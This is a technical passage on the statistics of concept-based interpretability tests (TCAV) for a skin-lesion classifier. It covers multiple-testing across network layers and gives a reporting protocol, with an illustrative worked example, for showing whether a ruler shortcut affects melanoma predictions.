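A non-significant result can come from too few runs. At a layer where every run gives 0 or 1, each run shows only the direction of the influence. With 20 runs, a two-sided test against chance at the 5% level requires at least 15 to agree, so an influence that appeared in 14 would not be significant.

The concept may also combine things that affect the output in opposite ways. Storås and colleagues found that the network associated instruments marked with the number 20 with the abnormal class, while the pasted tubes seemed to favour the normal class. Suppose tubes shift the activation along $(1,0)$ and marked instruments shift it along $(0,1)$. If the positive set contains equal numbers of each, the difference-of-means CAV is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. If the gradient of the abnormal output is $(-1,\ 1)$, the concept sensitivity is zero even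 though each kind of instrument has a large effect, and more runs would not fix this.

To support a claim that a model does not rely on a shortcut, the developer has to decide how large an effect would matter and then obtain a confidence interval that excludes effects of that size. For example, suppose adding a ruler to 300 photographs changes none of their classifications. The upper 95% limit for the true rate of change is then about 1%. With 30 photographs and no changes, the limit is about 10%, which would be too high for most clinical purposes. These limits apply only to the tested shortcut, and only if the edited photographs resemble real ones and represent the device's intended patients.

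### The cost of choosing a layer afterwards

An analyst who tests several layers and reports the most interesting one has a higher chance of a false positive than the stated significance level. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect at any layer, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40 .$$

Scores at neighbouring layers are rarely independent, because they come from the same network and images. If the ten test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, the chance falls as that correlation rises:

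| Correlation between layers | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even when results from different layers have a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive across ten tests is more than twice the stated 5%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of layers, so each of the ten tests must meet a threshold of 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5% whatever the correlation, but it makes real effects harder to detect when the layers are closely related.

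The analyst can account for the correlation between layers by creating, say, 200 fake concepts from random images, putting each through the whole procedure, and recording its largest test statistic across the ten layers. The real concept counts as significant only if its own largest statistic exceeds 95% of those values. Using the same images at every layer preserves the correlation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it.

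A developer who wants to show that a shortcut is absent has the opposite temptation, to report only a layer where the test is non-significant. If the shortcut is real and each of ten independent layer tests has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one is non-significant is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Correcting the threshold for multiple tests would make such a layer easier to find, because each test would be less likely to detect the shortcut.

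The FDA asks developers to specify in advance how they will handle multiple tests in performance studies, and warns that choosing analyses afterwards can bias the results. It does not discuss layers, but testing a concept at several layers also involves multiple tests.

### A reporting protocol for one shortcut claim

This protocol combines the FDA's advice on performance studies, the pathology recommendations and the experiments with control classifiers. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its thresholds are illustrative. The claim to be tested is that adding a ruler to an image does not materially increase the number of harmless moles that a ResNet-50 classifies as melanoma.

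1. **Define the claim.** Name the classifier version, the patients and the largest acceptable effect. Here, the limit is an increase of 2 percentage points in false alarms.
2. **Fix the layers and analysis.** Choose layers 3.4, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.1 before computing any scores. Use difference-of-means CAVs with 30 sets of negative images, and correct the p-values for four tests. Layer 4.2 would give only zeros and ones, so report the size of its response in logits instead.
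3. **Check the concept.** Match the photographs with and without rulers by diagnosis, lesion size, brightness and hospital. Report CAV accuracy on patients whose photographs did not contribute to the CAV. Mark layers below 80% as uninterpretable, but keep them in the table.
4. **Repeat the training.** Train five classifiers with different random seeds and report each one. The claim concerns only the version that the developer will release, and the others show how much the scores depend on training.
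5. **Run matched controls.** Train positive controls in which rulers accompany melanoma to different known degrees. Train 19 negative controls on photographs in which rulers are equally common in both diagnoses. If the released classifier belonged with the negative controls, its ruler effect would exceed all 19 only 5% of the time.
6. **Edit photographs.** Add a realistic ruler to photographs of harmless moles, and separately add a neutral strip of the same size in the same place. Confirm that the positive controls respond to the ruler.
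7. **Test real patients.** Report specificity at each hospital for photographs with and without rulers. Matching by lesion type helps separate the effect of the ruler from the doctor's reason for using it.

The developer should also set a rule for disagreement before seeing the results:

- If significant scores point in opposite directions, report the concept scores as inconclusive, even if one layer looks more plausible.
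- If no score is significant, state the weakest planted shortcut that the same procedure detected. The scores give no reassurance about anything weaker.
- If the scores agree with one another but conflict with the edited photographs, report both and look for features that usually accompany rulers. Withhold the claim until further tests explain the conflict.
- Accept the claim only if the confidence interval from the edited photographs lies wholly below the limit and the results from real patients do not contradict it.

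Suppose the released classifier gives these made-up results:

| Layer | CAV accuracy | TCAV score | Null score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 3.5 | 89% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 4.0 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4.1 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.008 |

An analyst free to choose the layer could report that rulers raise the melanoma output, lower it, or have no significant effect. Under the rule, the concept scores are inconclusive.

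The developer then edits 400 photographs of moles that the classifier had correctly classified as harmless. Adding a ruler changes 22 of the classifications to melanoma, and adding the neutral strip changes 6. Four photographs change in both tests, so 18 change only with the ruler and 2 only with the strip. The ruler causes 16 more false alarms than the strip, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.2 points.

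The interval excludes zero, which is evidence that the ruler increases false alarms. It also extends well above the limit of 2 points, so the developer cannot make the claim. The developer could retrain the classifier on photographs in which rulers are equally common in both diagnoses, but would then have to repeat the protocol on it with new test photographs.
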